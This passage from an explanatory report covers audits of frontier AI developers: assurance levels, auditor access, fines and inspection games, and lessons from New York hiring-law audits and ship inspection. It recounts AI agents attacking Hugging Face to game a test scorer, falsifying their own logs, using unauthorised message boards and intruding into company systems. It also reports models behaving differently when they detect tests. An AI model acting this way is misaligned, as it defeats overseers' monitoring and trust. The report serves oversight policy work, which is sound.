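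The most direct evidence is in the records of internal deployment. The auditor can check whether the monitoring system has logs for each agent on the company's list. If Larkfield lists 50 agents and leaves five of them unmonitored, an auditor who checks ten at random has about a 69 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five. Checking 20 raises this detection probability, the chance that an audit finds an existing violation, to about 93 per cent. But the coding agent is not on the list, so sampling from the list cannot find it, however many agents the auditor checks. The auditor should first find out whether the list is complete, for example by tracing every account that has changed the company's code back to a person or a listed agent.

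### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company reports about itself.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system; some internal documents; a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
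| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; decision and incident records; staff from several departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; detailed computing records; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
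| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus several independent teams, surprise visits and checks of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, Larkfield's auditor would read the monitoring policy, accept a written statement that staff follow it, and ask who is responsible. The auditor could report finding no glaring problem, but would probably miss the coding agent because the people who wrote the documents did not know to include it.

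An AAL-2 auditor would spend months comparing the policy with logs and interviewing engineers. It would have a good chance of finding the agent, since Larkfield was careless rather than dishonest. If a manager had told the team to keep the agent off the list, the auditor might well miss it, because AAL-2 assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor.

At AAL-3 such a manager would have a harder task, because the auditor could see that something had used computing power for five weeks and could insist on knowing what it was. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues envision it for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China, though they think domestic regulators might eventually need it too.

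They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI now, and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and agreeing on methods. The two higher levels were not yet feasible, but might become so during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

AAL-2 is a sensible place to start because it is good at catching carelessness. But a company has more reason to hide a violation when the penalty is large, so legislators who attach heavy fines to audit findings may need a higher level of assurance than a voluntary scheme does. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. Otherwise a company could avoid a bad finding by withholding evidence.

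Anthropic gave METR deeper access in October than OpenAI gave its assessors in November. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

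METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Without the architecture, it cannot have the complete view that AAL-3 requires, though it could learn a great deal about whether Anthropic monitors its agents. Anthropic's other evaluators see less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

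### What METR could see after the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face shows how much outside investigators' conclusions depend on the records they receive. On 29 July 2026, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Six closely matched questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misconduct.

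The three investigators expected to spend two days on site. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could not show what the other agents had been doing. The investigators described the gaps in their draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

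They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Agents had also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries. According to Redwood Research's summary of the investigation, all the false entries the investigators found were small, easy-to-spot trials, and the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Even so, an auditor can no longer assume that a log is accurate just because no employee has altered it.

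METR checked whether its evidence was complete, much as Larkfield's auditor should check the list of agents. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its data had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, its data covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

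METR could not test the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. METR could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction, but transcripts the investigators had collected themselves would have been stronger evidence.

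METR also could not rule out that it had missed subtler falsification, or that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, although other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. One copy working for METR summarised a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. METR found no evidence that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

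The largest gap came from the agreed scope, which excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another one. It also excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The main source on why the safeguards failed is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but METR did not see the report before publication or confirm its claims.

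METR's work does not fit neatly into any of the four levels. The investigators read more of the agents' reasoning than an AAL-1 auditor might, but they had six days on site and examined one incident, while an AAL-2 audit takes months and covers the company's practices. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it does not establish whether OpenAI had kept its safety commitments, which a compliance auditor in Illinois would have to decide.

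### Models that behave differently in tests

Even with full access to a model, an auditor may not see how it normally behaves. In August, researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models did the same tasks somewhat differently depending on who the user appeared to be, according to Krywko. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones don't, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

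This weakens a finding of compliance without making it false. Suppose Larkfield's framework permits a release only if the model tries to escape in fewer than 1 per cent of test runs. The auditor does 1,000 runs and sees no attempt. If the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, its true rate of attempts is very probably below 0.3 per cent. (When an event never occurs in n independent trials, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n.) If the model behaves well only because it recognises the tests, the result is almost no evidence about ordinary use, and another 10,000 runs of the same kind would not help. In both cases the auditor can truthfully report that Larkfield met its own standard.

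In a June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) observed that the model reasoned about its test environment. METR warned that it could become more concerned about catastrophe if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It argues that traditional pre-release testing cannot settle this, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Apollo Research (2026) similarly warned in May that without deeper access, outsiders might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Both organisations would like more access for their own work, but the arithmetic above supports their argument, since more tests of the same kind cannot correct for a model that recognises them.

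Chiodo's answer is to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such samples do not let an auditor anticipate new problems. An auditor probably needs both samples and tests, because records of ordinary use can show how often a known problem occurs, while a test can create a situation that has not yet arisen. METR cannot see customer data at Anthropic, so any sample it takes there would have to come from the company's own use of its models.

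A model's ability to recognise tests does not weaken findings about people, such as whether a manager at Larkfield approved a release four days too early. An auditor can therefore be more confident that a company followed its procedures than that the procedures made its model safe.

### Findings that go out of date

Outside testers have often had little time with a model before its release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects examples from developers' and testers' reports. METR had two weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

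A yearly auditor has more time, but the company keeps changing after the audit ends. Larkfield's auditor might correctly report in February that the company monitors all its agents. In April Larkfield could train a new model whose agents can start other agents that the existing monitoring system does not cover. A hospital that read the February report in June could not know that it no longer applied.

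Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated tools would continuously watch anything that can change overnight, such as a system's settings. At Larkfield, such a tool could raise an alert on the first day an unmonitored account changed the company's code.

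They also propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards. A material change in those conditions would downgrade the finding until the auditor had looked again. Such a downgrade would have warned the hospital in April. But experts have not agreed on how large a change must be to count as material. A strict rule could set off a new review with every minor update, but under a loose one, small changes could add up to a different system without a new review.

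What triggers an audit matters just as much. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company used the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack only internally and never intended to release it. An audit before each release would have missed that model. A law would also have to cover training runs or internal use, as the FRONTIER Act's assessments would.

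The Decoder reports that after the attack, METR called on companies to log all such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the work. METR's investigators could not test the main model because OpenAI had locked it away, perhaps for good security reasons. A duty to investigate could also require the developer to preserve the model and let investigators use it in a secure environment.

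### Too few auditors for the work

Judging by the agreements that companies have announced, few people do this work. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo planned to put six into OpenAI. Four outside organisations assess OpenAI and three assess Anthropic, but METR works for both, so there are only six in total. Some have narrow specialities, and none has a contract to audit either company as a whole. In October, Anthropic was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

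Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow methods developed over decades. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with what Anthropic's employees produce. Other security specialists in the article were more enthusiastic about the arrangement. Krell is right if the six are supposed to vouch for the whole company, but they could do a good job on a narrower question, such as whether monitoring covers every internal agent.

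Whoever pays for audits, money is probably a smaller obstacle than the shortage of experienced auditors, which more money would not immediately fix. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These figures may be too low for a complicated incident, since METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days. But even if an AAL-2 audit cost $5 million, auditing five developers would cost $25 million a year, which companies with billions in revenue could easily afford.

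AI can do some of the work, and METR had to use it. If each of the 1,300 transcripts ran to a million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 30 years to read them all. But the AI doing the reading may share the faults of the AI under investigation. An auditor could reduce that risk by having a different developer's model check a sample of the analysis. The auditor could protect the company's secrets by running a freely downloadable model on the company's own computers. People would still have to decide what to look for and whether to believe the answers.

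Even a modest programme would soon use up the available experts. If two teams each took four months to complete an AAL-2 audit, auditing five developers once would take 20 of their combined 24 working months a year. The remaining four months would have to cover all new training runs and serious incidents in the industry, and California's lawsuit alleges some 80 incidents at OpenAI alone.

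## How often to audit and how much to penalise

Auditors are scarce, so legislators may hope to require fewer audits and compensate with heavier fines. Whether this works depends partly on how much a company expects to lose by breaking a rule, which is fairly easy to calculate. It also depends on how enforcement officials respond once companies start complying, because their response can undo the effect of a higher fine.

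### When a violation pays

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if its gain, G, is larger than the loss it expects. That loss depends on the inspection rate p (the share of firms, models or deployments that someone inspects in a given period), the detection probability q (the chance that an inspection finds a violation that exists) and the sanction S, which covers everything the company loses if it gets caught. The chance of getting caught is p × q, so the company complies if

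p × q × S > G

The economist Gary Becker based a theory of punishment on this kind of comparison in *Crime and Punishment* in 1968.

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, could earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model before outside testers have finished testing it. An auditor comes every year (p = 1) and has a 30 per cent chance of discovering the early release (q = 0.3). All these figures are invented. Larkfield complies only if the expected sanction, 0.3 × S, is more than $500 million, so S must exceed about $1.67 billion. The sanction has to be more than three times the gain because the auditor would miss the violation seven times out of ten.

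If the auditor came once every three years, the fine S would have to exceed $5 billion. If the auditor came every year and had a 90 per cent chance of finding the violation, a fine of about $556 million would be enough. Tripling q, the chance that an audit finds the violation, therefore deters as much as tripling the fine, and a better audit also catches honest mistakes.

Auditors who review several past years have more than one chance to notice a violation. If the early release left a permanent trace in Larkfield's decision log, and three yearly auditors each had an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing it, the chance of at least one noticing would be about 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³). The necessary sanction then falls to about $760 million.

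More frequent audits help most when the gain builds up over time. If leaving out a safeguard saves Larkfield $10 million a week, it can save $520 million between yearly audits, and the sanction S must exceed $1.73 billion. With an audit every six months, it can save only $260 million, which halves the necessary sanction. Larkfield gets the whole benefit of an early release at once, so a second audit that year would help only by giving another chance to detect the release.

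The formula also assumes that a sanction follows every detection. In Illinois, the attorney general would still have to sue. If the attorney general sued over only half the violations auditors found, sanctions would need to be twice as large, or $3.33 billion in the first example.

Few lapses are this calculated. Nobody at Larkfield compared gains with fines before leaving the coding agent unmonitored, but somebody had decided how much to spend on keeping a complete list of agents. For careless violations, G is the money a company saves by taking less care, and we can use the condition to check whether care is worth the expense.

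### What the penalties would cost a large developer

As an example of a real company's scale, Anthropic stated a run rate of over $47 billion in May 2026. A run rate scales up sales from a recent short period, often a month, to a full year, so a fast-growing company's run rate can be much higher than its annual turnover. If monthly sales rose steadily from $1 billion in January to $4 billion in December, the run rate would end the year at $48 billion, but turnover for the year would be $30 billion.

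The table uses $47 billion for both EU turnover and lost sales, and keeps the invented 30 per cent chance of detection.

| Sanction | Most it could cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, for a repeat violation | $3 million | $0.9 million |
| FRONTIER Act, for one violation lasting a year | $365 million | about $110 million |
| EU, 3 per cent of turnover | $1.41 billion | about $423 million |
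| Two weeks' lost sales | $1.8 billion | about $541 million |

Of the penalties in the table, only the loss of two weeks' sales would outweigh a gain of $500 million, and only slightly. The EU figure is also too high, because the EU calculates its fine from the previous financial year's turnover. If that turnover were $30 billion, the maximum fine would be $900 million and the expected loss $270 million. The chance of detection doesn't affect the order of the rows, but it does affect whether any of the penalties is large enough to outweigh the gain.

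The Illinois penalty is too small to deter a profitable early release. The state would have to prove more than 550 violations at the full $3 million each to reach $1.67 billion. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the amount also depends on the severity of the violation, and the act does not require developers to have a framework until January 2028.

But some violations are worth far less than $500 million. Monitoring the coding agent for five weeks might have cost Larkfield $200,000. A 30 per cent chance of paying the Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation is an expected loss of $300,000, so Larkfield would do better to monitor the agent. The Illinois act can make cheap precautions worthwhile, and these might have prevented a good many accidents, but it does much less to deter a developer from deliberately committing a violation to get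 ahead of competitors.

The U.S. House bill counts each day of a violation separately, while the Illinois act has no such rule. Under the bill, the same five-week lapse could cost Larkfield up to $35 million. Counting by the day suits violations that continue, such as missing monitoring, because the fine grows with the developer's gain. It suits an early release less well, since a lawyer could argue that the violation lasted only the four days until the testers delivered their results.

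The bill also lets the US attorney general ask a court for an injunction to make a developer comply. An injunction that kept a model off the market could cost the developer far more than the daily fine. The lost sales would also grow with the company, whereas a fixed fine that hurts a developer this year may be trivial once its revenue has doubled.

Suppose Larkfield released its model two weeks early and gained two weeks of sales. If the chance of detection were 30 per cent, a suspension would have to last almost seven weeks (2 ÷ 0.3) for the expected loss of sales to match that gain. The suspension would also harm customers. A hospital that had built its records system on the model, for example, would lose access to the model for almost seven weeks because of a decision it had no part in. Larkfield would also lose less than the value of its lost sales, because it would save some of the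 cost of running the model.

Raising S can also lower q, because heavy fines give a company more reason to hide violations and may make an auditor hesitate to report them. If a legislature doubled the fine and the chance of detection fell from 30 to 15 per cent as a result, the expected loss would stay the same.

### Why higher fines can leave the violation rate unchanged

So far p has been a fixed number, but in practice an office with a limited budget chooses it and would rather not pay for inspections that find nothing. Game theorists call this problem the inspection game. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a handbook chapter, surveys its many versions.

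In a simple version, an office pays c for each inspection and receives a benefit B whenever it catches a violation. If Larkfield violates with probability v, and an inspection catches a violation that has occurred with probability q, the inspection is worth v × q × B on average. The office wants to inspect only if that is more than c.

If Larkfield always violated, the office would always inspect, and with a large enough fine Larkfield would stop. If Larkfield always complied, the office would save its money, and Larkfield would start violating again. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably, at rates that leave the other with no reason to change. For the office, an inspection must be worth exactly what it costs, so v × q × B = c, or

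v = c / (qB)

Larkfield's expected penalty must equal its gain, so p = G / (qS). The sanction, S, appears in this formula for inspections but not in the one for violations.

Suppose an inspection costs $3 million, the office values a caught violation at $100 million, and q is still 0.3. Larkfield then violates 10 per cent of the time (3 ÷ (0.3 × 100)). With a gain of $500 million and a sanction of $2.5 billion, the office inspects two times in three. If the legislature doubles the sanction to $5 billion, Larkfield at first violates less often. The office then finds fewer violations and cuts back to inspecting one time in three, and Larkfield returns to violating 10 per cent of the time. The public saves money on inspections but gets no more compliance. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew this conclusion about crime and policing in 1989, and it surprised people who assumed that harsher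 penalties reduce crime.

This result holds only if S is large enough to deter a developer that is certain to be inspected, which means that q × S must exceed G. If the fine were the Illinois maximum of $3 million and the gain were $500 million, Larkfield would violate every time, however often anyone inspected.

The problem gets worse when several governments share the benefit. Suppose that n jurisdictions each pay the full cost of their own inspections, but that catching a violation protects all of them equally, so each counts only B/n. Each will inspect only if v × q × B/n is at least c, and the violation rate rises to

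v = nc / (qB)

With four jurisdictions, Larkfield violates 40 per cent of the time instead of 10. With more than ten jurisdictions, none would find inspection worthwhile even if Larkfield violated every time. The real violation rate could be even higher, because each office may hope another will catch the violation first.

### What a binding minimum changes

The office has this problem because it can cut back inspections whenever they stop finding anything. A law that sets a minimum inspection rate removes that choice. Avenhaus and colleagues also analyse inspectors who can publicly commit to a plan, and show that such inspectors can induce compliance that is not achievable in the simple game.

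With a sanction of $2.5 billion, the legal minimum has to exceed two inspections every three years to deter Larkfield. If the law requires one every year, Larkfield's expected loss from a violation is $750 million, so it complies. With one every two years, the expected loss is only $375 million, and a violation is still profitable. The office would then add inspections until it returned to two every three years, and Larkfield would again violate 10 per cent of the time. In this model, a minimum that is too low therefore has no effect, even if everyone obeys it.

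Once the minimum inspection rate is binding, higher fines become useful again. With a sanction of $5 billion, any minimum above one inspection in three years is enough, which would save scarce auditors much work. A binding minimum also stops jurisdictions from waiting for one another to inspect, if they agree on who does it. Regional agreements on ship inspection set targets for much the same reason.

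However, a successful minimum looks like a waste of money. If Larkfield always complies, the office spends $3 million a year and never catches anything, and a finance ministry could easily conclude that the audits should stop. Laws like the Illinois act partly avoid this by making developers pay for a yearly audit, so no official can cancel it to save money. But the attorney general can still decide that a lawsuit costs too much. The game then applies to enforcement instead of inspection, and c is the cost of suing.

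All this depends on assumptions that are only roughly true: both sides know all the numbers, the company violates deliberately, inspectors never report a violation that didn't happen, and the size of the fine does not affect q. Another assumption is that the office cares about catching violations and gets no credit for preventing them. An official who values prevention would keep inspecting a well-behaved company, so violations would be rarer than the formula predicts.

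The model also assumes that the office gains nothing from the fine itself. Under the Illinois act, penalties go into a fund of the attorney general's, so a larger fine does make enforcement somewhat more attractive there. A $3 million fine, added to a benefit of $100 million, would lower the violation rate only from 10 to 9.7 per cent. A billion-dollar fine would have a large effect, but the office might then look for violations to fund itself.

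### More inspections of Gujarat's factories

A minimum rate works in the model because every inspection carries the same threat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested more frequent inspection by the state regulator in Gujarat, where the same researchers had studied private pollution auditors. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants, bringing it closer to the minimum in its own rules, and the researchers required it to choose the plants for the extra visits at random.

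Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers suspect that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants, since these random visits found few extreme polluters. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants got fewer than one of these discretionary inspections a year, while the dirtiest might get ten.

This result fits the formula if S was close to zero for most plants. The Gujarat regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an inspector. Doubling p has little effect when the sanction is nearly zero. A legislature could get the same disappointing result if it required more AI audits without making it likely that someone would act on an ordinary breach.

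Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Its choices had this advantage even though, they found, it had poor information about how much each plant polluted. They also found that better monitoring would cut emissions.

Evidence from American workplaces is similar. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a conference paper, used machine learning to predict where inspections by the federal safety agency would prevent the most injuries. It estimated that the agency could prevent 66 per cent more injuries at the sites it inspected, at no extra cost and without weakening the deterrent for everyone else. This estimate comes from a simulation, and the agency had records from a great many workplaces, whereas five AI developers would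 be too few to train such a model.

An office could still use a simpler kind of targeting, inspecting a company more often after it has broken a rule. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies the gains from enforcing environmental rules this way. Illinois triples the maximum fine after a first violation but keeps the audit yearly. If a serious finding led to quarterly checks for two years, their cost and embarrassment would become part of S. The office would also learn more about the company most likely to need watching.

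### New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City already requires yearly audits of some algorithms, and the results are a reason for caution about what p means in practice. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and gender bias every year, publish the results, and post a notice for applicants. On paper p is 1, because every covered tool must be audited each year.

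For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, or fewer than 5 per cent in each case. These numbers are hard to interpret because an employer with no report on its website may be breaking the law, may use no such software, or may have decided that its software is not covered. Employers have a lot of freedom to make that decision, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation is true.

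A later search did not find many more. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public report up to early November 2024, sixteen months after enforcement began, and found 44, covering 116 audits. They note that even some of the auditors have argued that such audits do not fully evaluate a hiring system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives some reasons. The city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They also allow an audit to leave out some historical data if the report discloses the choice.

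Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account by one of the partners in the student study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits and notices. This affects enforcement as well as fairness, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was supposed to deal with complaints and violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement, calling it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations. The city department had found one, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports.

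If all 17 were real violations, the department had about a 6 per cent chance of detecting a violation at these companies. Penalties start at $500, according to N'dure, who has written a guide to the law for employers. At that rate, a company could expect to lose about $30 per violation at the minimum penalty, far less than the cost of hiring an auditor.

The department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post their audits, according to the Comptroller's statement, reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An employer who ignored the whole law was therefore harder to catch than one who posted a defective report. Complaints could have helped, but three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software were misrouted, N'dure writes. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,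 NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

Frontier developers could not escape notice in this way, because they are few and well known, and Illinois will publish a list of those that have filed disclosure statements. But the same problem can occur inside a company. Larkfield's engineers decided for themselves what counted as a deployment, much as employers in New York decide whether their software counts as a hiring tool.

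### What to sample when there are only a few developers

An office responsible for five developers can inspect all of them every year, so the share of companies inspected is a poor measure of deterrence. A violation happens in a particular place, such as one unmonitored agent, and deterrence depends on the chance that an auditor looks there. If Larkfield has 40 deployments and its auditor examines four, each deployment faces an inspection rate of 10 per cent, even though the rate for the company as a whole is 100 per cent.

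The sample should therefore cover models, deployments and controls. The models should include internal ones, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. An auditor that tests each model but not its deployments can miss an internal copy with permission to change code. Controls need sampling too, because monitoring that works for the customer chatbot may not be connected to the coding agent. A control that protects everything, such as the system that guards the weights, needs only one thorough check.

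An auditor can deter more violations with the same effort by checking more often where violations save the developer the most money. Suppose eight of Larkfield's 40 deployments can reach the internet or the company's code, and skipping a control saves $4 million on each of those eight and $1 million on each of the other 32. The auditor has time for 16 checks, each with a 30 per cent chance of finding a violation.

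If the auditor picks 16 deployments at random, each has a 40 per cent chance of inspection. The sanction must then exceed $33.3 million to deter violations in the eight risky deployments (4 ÷ 0.12). If the auditor instead checks all eight and picks eight of the others at random, the sanction need only exceed $13.3 million to deter violations in both groups (4 ÷ 0.3 and 1 ÷ 0.075). Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasted two weeks could cost that much. The best inspection rate for each group is proportional to the gain from a violation there.

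That rule keeps the necessary fine as low as possible, but it takes no account of harm. A control that costs almost nothing to maintain may be the only thing that prevents a catastrophe. An auditor should check such a control in every audit, even if no one would gain by neglecting it.

An auditor also won't know the gains very accurately. Gujarat's regulator was often wrong about which plants were dirtiest. The eight random checks at Larkfield can help reveal such mistakes. If the auditor keeps finding problems in deployments that everyone considered harmless, it should move those deployments into the group it always checks. It must still spend some of its effort looking for agents that are missing from Larkfield's list.

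### When to arrive unannounced

A company given a month's notice of an audit may spend the month tidying up. This can be a good thing when the violations are careless. Larkfield's managers might go through their agents before the visit, find the unmonitored one and fix it. The audit would then have made the company safer even though the auditor had nothing to report.

Surprise matters when a company can comply for the visit and then stop. Suppose monitoring slows Larkfield's agents down, so a manager turns it off on seven days out of ten. If the manager knows when the auditor is coming, the auditor has almost no chance of catching this by watching the system that day. One check on a random day has a 70 per cent chance of finding the monitoring off, and three independent checks have a 97 per cent chance of finding it off at least once. In this case, a few short surprise visits are more useful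 than a long announced one.

Surprise matters much less when the evidence lasts. A manager who approved a release too early cannot undo it before the auditor arrives. The manager could alter the decision log, but an auditor can compare it with messages, staff interviews and the public release date. If reliable logs show when monitoring was on, the auditor can check every day of the past year without a surprise visit. Surprise is most useful when records are missing, or when someone could have falsified them, as OpenAI's agents tried to do during the Hugging Face attack.

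The Illinois act does not mention unannounced visits, and the FRONTIER Act gives a licensed verifier timely access "upon request", which could give the company some warning. The developer would also know about any extra assessment the Under Secretary ordered. Embedded evaluators are better placed to make surprise checks. METR's staff at Anthropic are already in the building, so they could pick an agent on any morning and ask for its monitoring records from the night before, if their agreement lets them choose.

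Some audit work needs advance notice, such as testing a model without its safeguards, which requires a secure environment, computing power and engineers who can run it. A team that arrived unannounced would waste most of its first week. The auditor can announce such a visit but keep the sample secret until the team arrives, so that Larkfield knows when the tests will start but not which models and deployments to prepare.

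## What ship inspection shows about regional agreements

Countries that want to cooperate on checking foreign AI models could borrow from the way they check foreign ships. Under port state control, a country's officials inspect foreign ships in its ports, and regional agreements coordinate their work. The system combines private auditors, minimum inspection rates and serious sanctions, and it has run for more than forty years without a world inspectorate.

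### How ports check foreign ships

A merchant ship flies the flag of the state where it is registered, and that state is primarily responsible for making it follow international rules. Many flag states leave technical surveys to classification societies, private bodies such as Lloyd's Register that issue safety certificates on a state's behalf. Shipowners usually pay the society, so it has much the same conflict of interest as an AI auditor. The flag state may be lenient too, because it earns registration fees and shipowners choose where to register.

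A port state has better reasons to be strict than the flag state, where the ship is registered, because a sinking tanker would pollute the port state's coast. Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010), in *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*, argue that checks are more credible when the state that inspects a ship is not the one that registers it. They trace port state inspections to an agreement that eight North Sea states signed in The Hague in 1978. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) followed in 1982, and nine regional agreements now cover most maritime countries.

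Each Paris member originally promised to inspect 25 per cent of the foreign ships that visited its ports. A quota like that is simple to verify, but it wastes effort when ports do not coordinate. Suppose every ship calls at four countries, and each country picks a quarter of its visitors at random. The four countries do enough inspections to see every ship once, but about 32 per cent of the ships get no inspection (0.75⁴), while others get two or more. Officials in a hurry could also fill the quota with well-kept ships that take little time to inspect.

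In 2011 the members replaced the quota with a risk profile for each ship. The profile covers the ship's type, age, flag and classification society, its operating company's record, and its deficiencies and detentions over the past 36 months. High-risk ships are due for inspection about every six months, while low-risk ships can wait two years or more. Each member carries out a fair share of the region's inspections, based on the traffic in its ports. Inspectors begin with the certificates and the ship's general condition, and how much more they check depends on the risk profile, according to *Port state control*, a guide from the Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen.

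The members could not divide the work without a shared database, which lets an inspector in Lisbon look up what an inspector in Hamburg found on the same ship a month earlier. The EU's maritime safety agency maintains the database, and anyone can search for a particular ship's published results. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists only six people in the agreement's secretariat in The Hague. All the inspectors work for national authorities.

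An inspector who finds a serious fault can detain the ship until it can sail without endangering people or unreasonably threatening the sea. The Paris members can refuse a ship access to their ports if it is detained repeatedly, sails away during a detention or fails to turn up at the agreed repair yard. They did this 45 times between 2023 and 2025, including 33 for repeated detentions.

The Paris MoU also puts flags on a white, grey or black list. It treats detention in 7 per cent of inspections as the most it will allow, and then makes an allowance for bad luck. A flag goes on the black list if its detentions over three years exceed

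Np + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(Np(1 − p))

where N is the number of inspections and p is 0.07. The factor 1.645 corresponds to 95 per cent certainty. Between 2023 and 2025, inspectors examined ships from Cameroon 138 times, which gives a limit of 15 detentions. They detained ships on 44 of those occasions, so Cameroon is on the black list, along with nine other flags. Forty flags are on the white list and 19 on the grey. Only ships from white-listed flags can qualify as low-risk, so a careful owner who chooses a well-run flag gets fewer inspections in return.

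The Paris MoU also rates classification societies, counting the detentions that involved faults for which a society was responsible. Over the same three years, the American Bureau of Shipping had five such detentions in 6,270 inspections, while the Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 11 in 273. Every port inspection therefore also checks a private auditor's work, much like the back-checks in Gujarat, and shipowners and flag states can see the results.

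### Inspections and detentions in 2025

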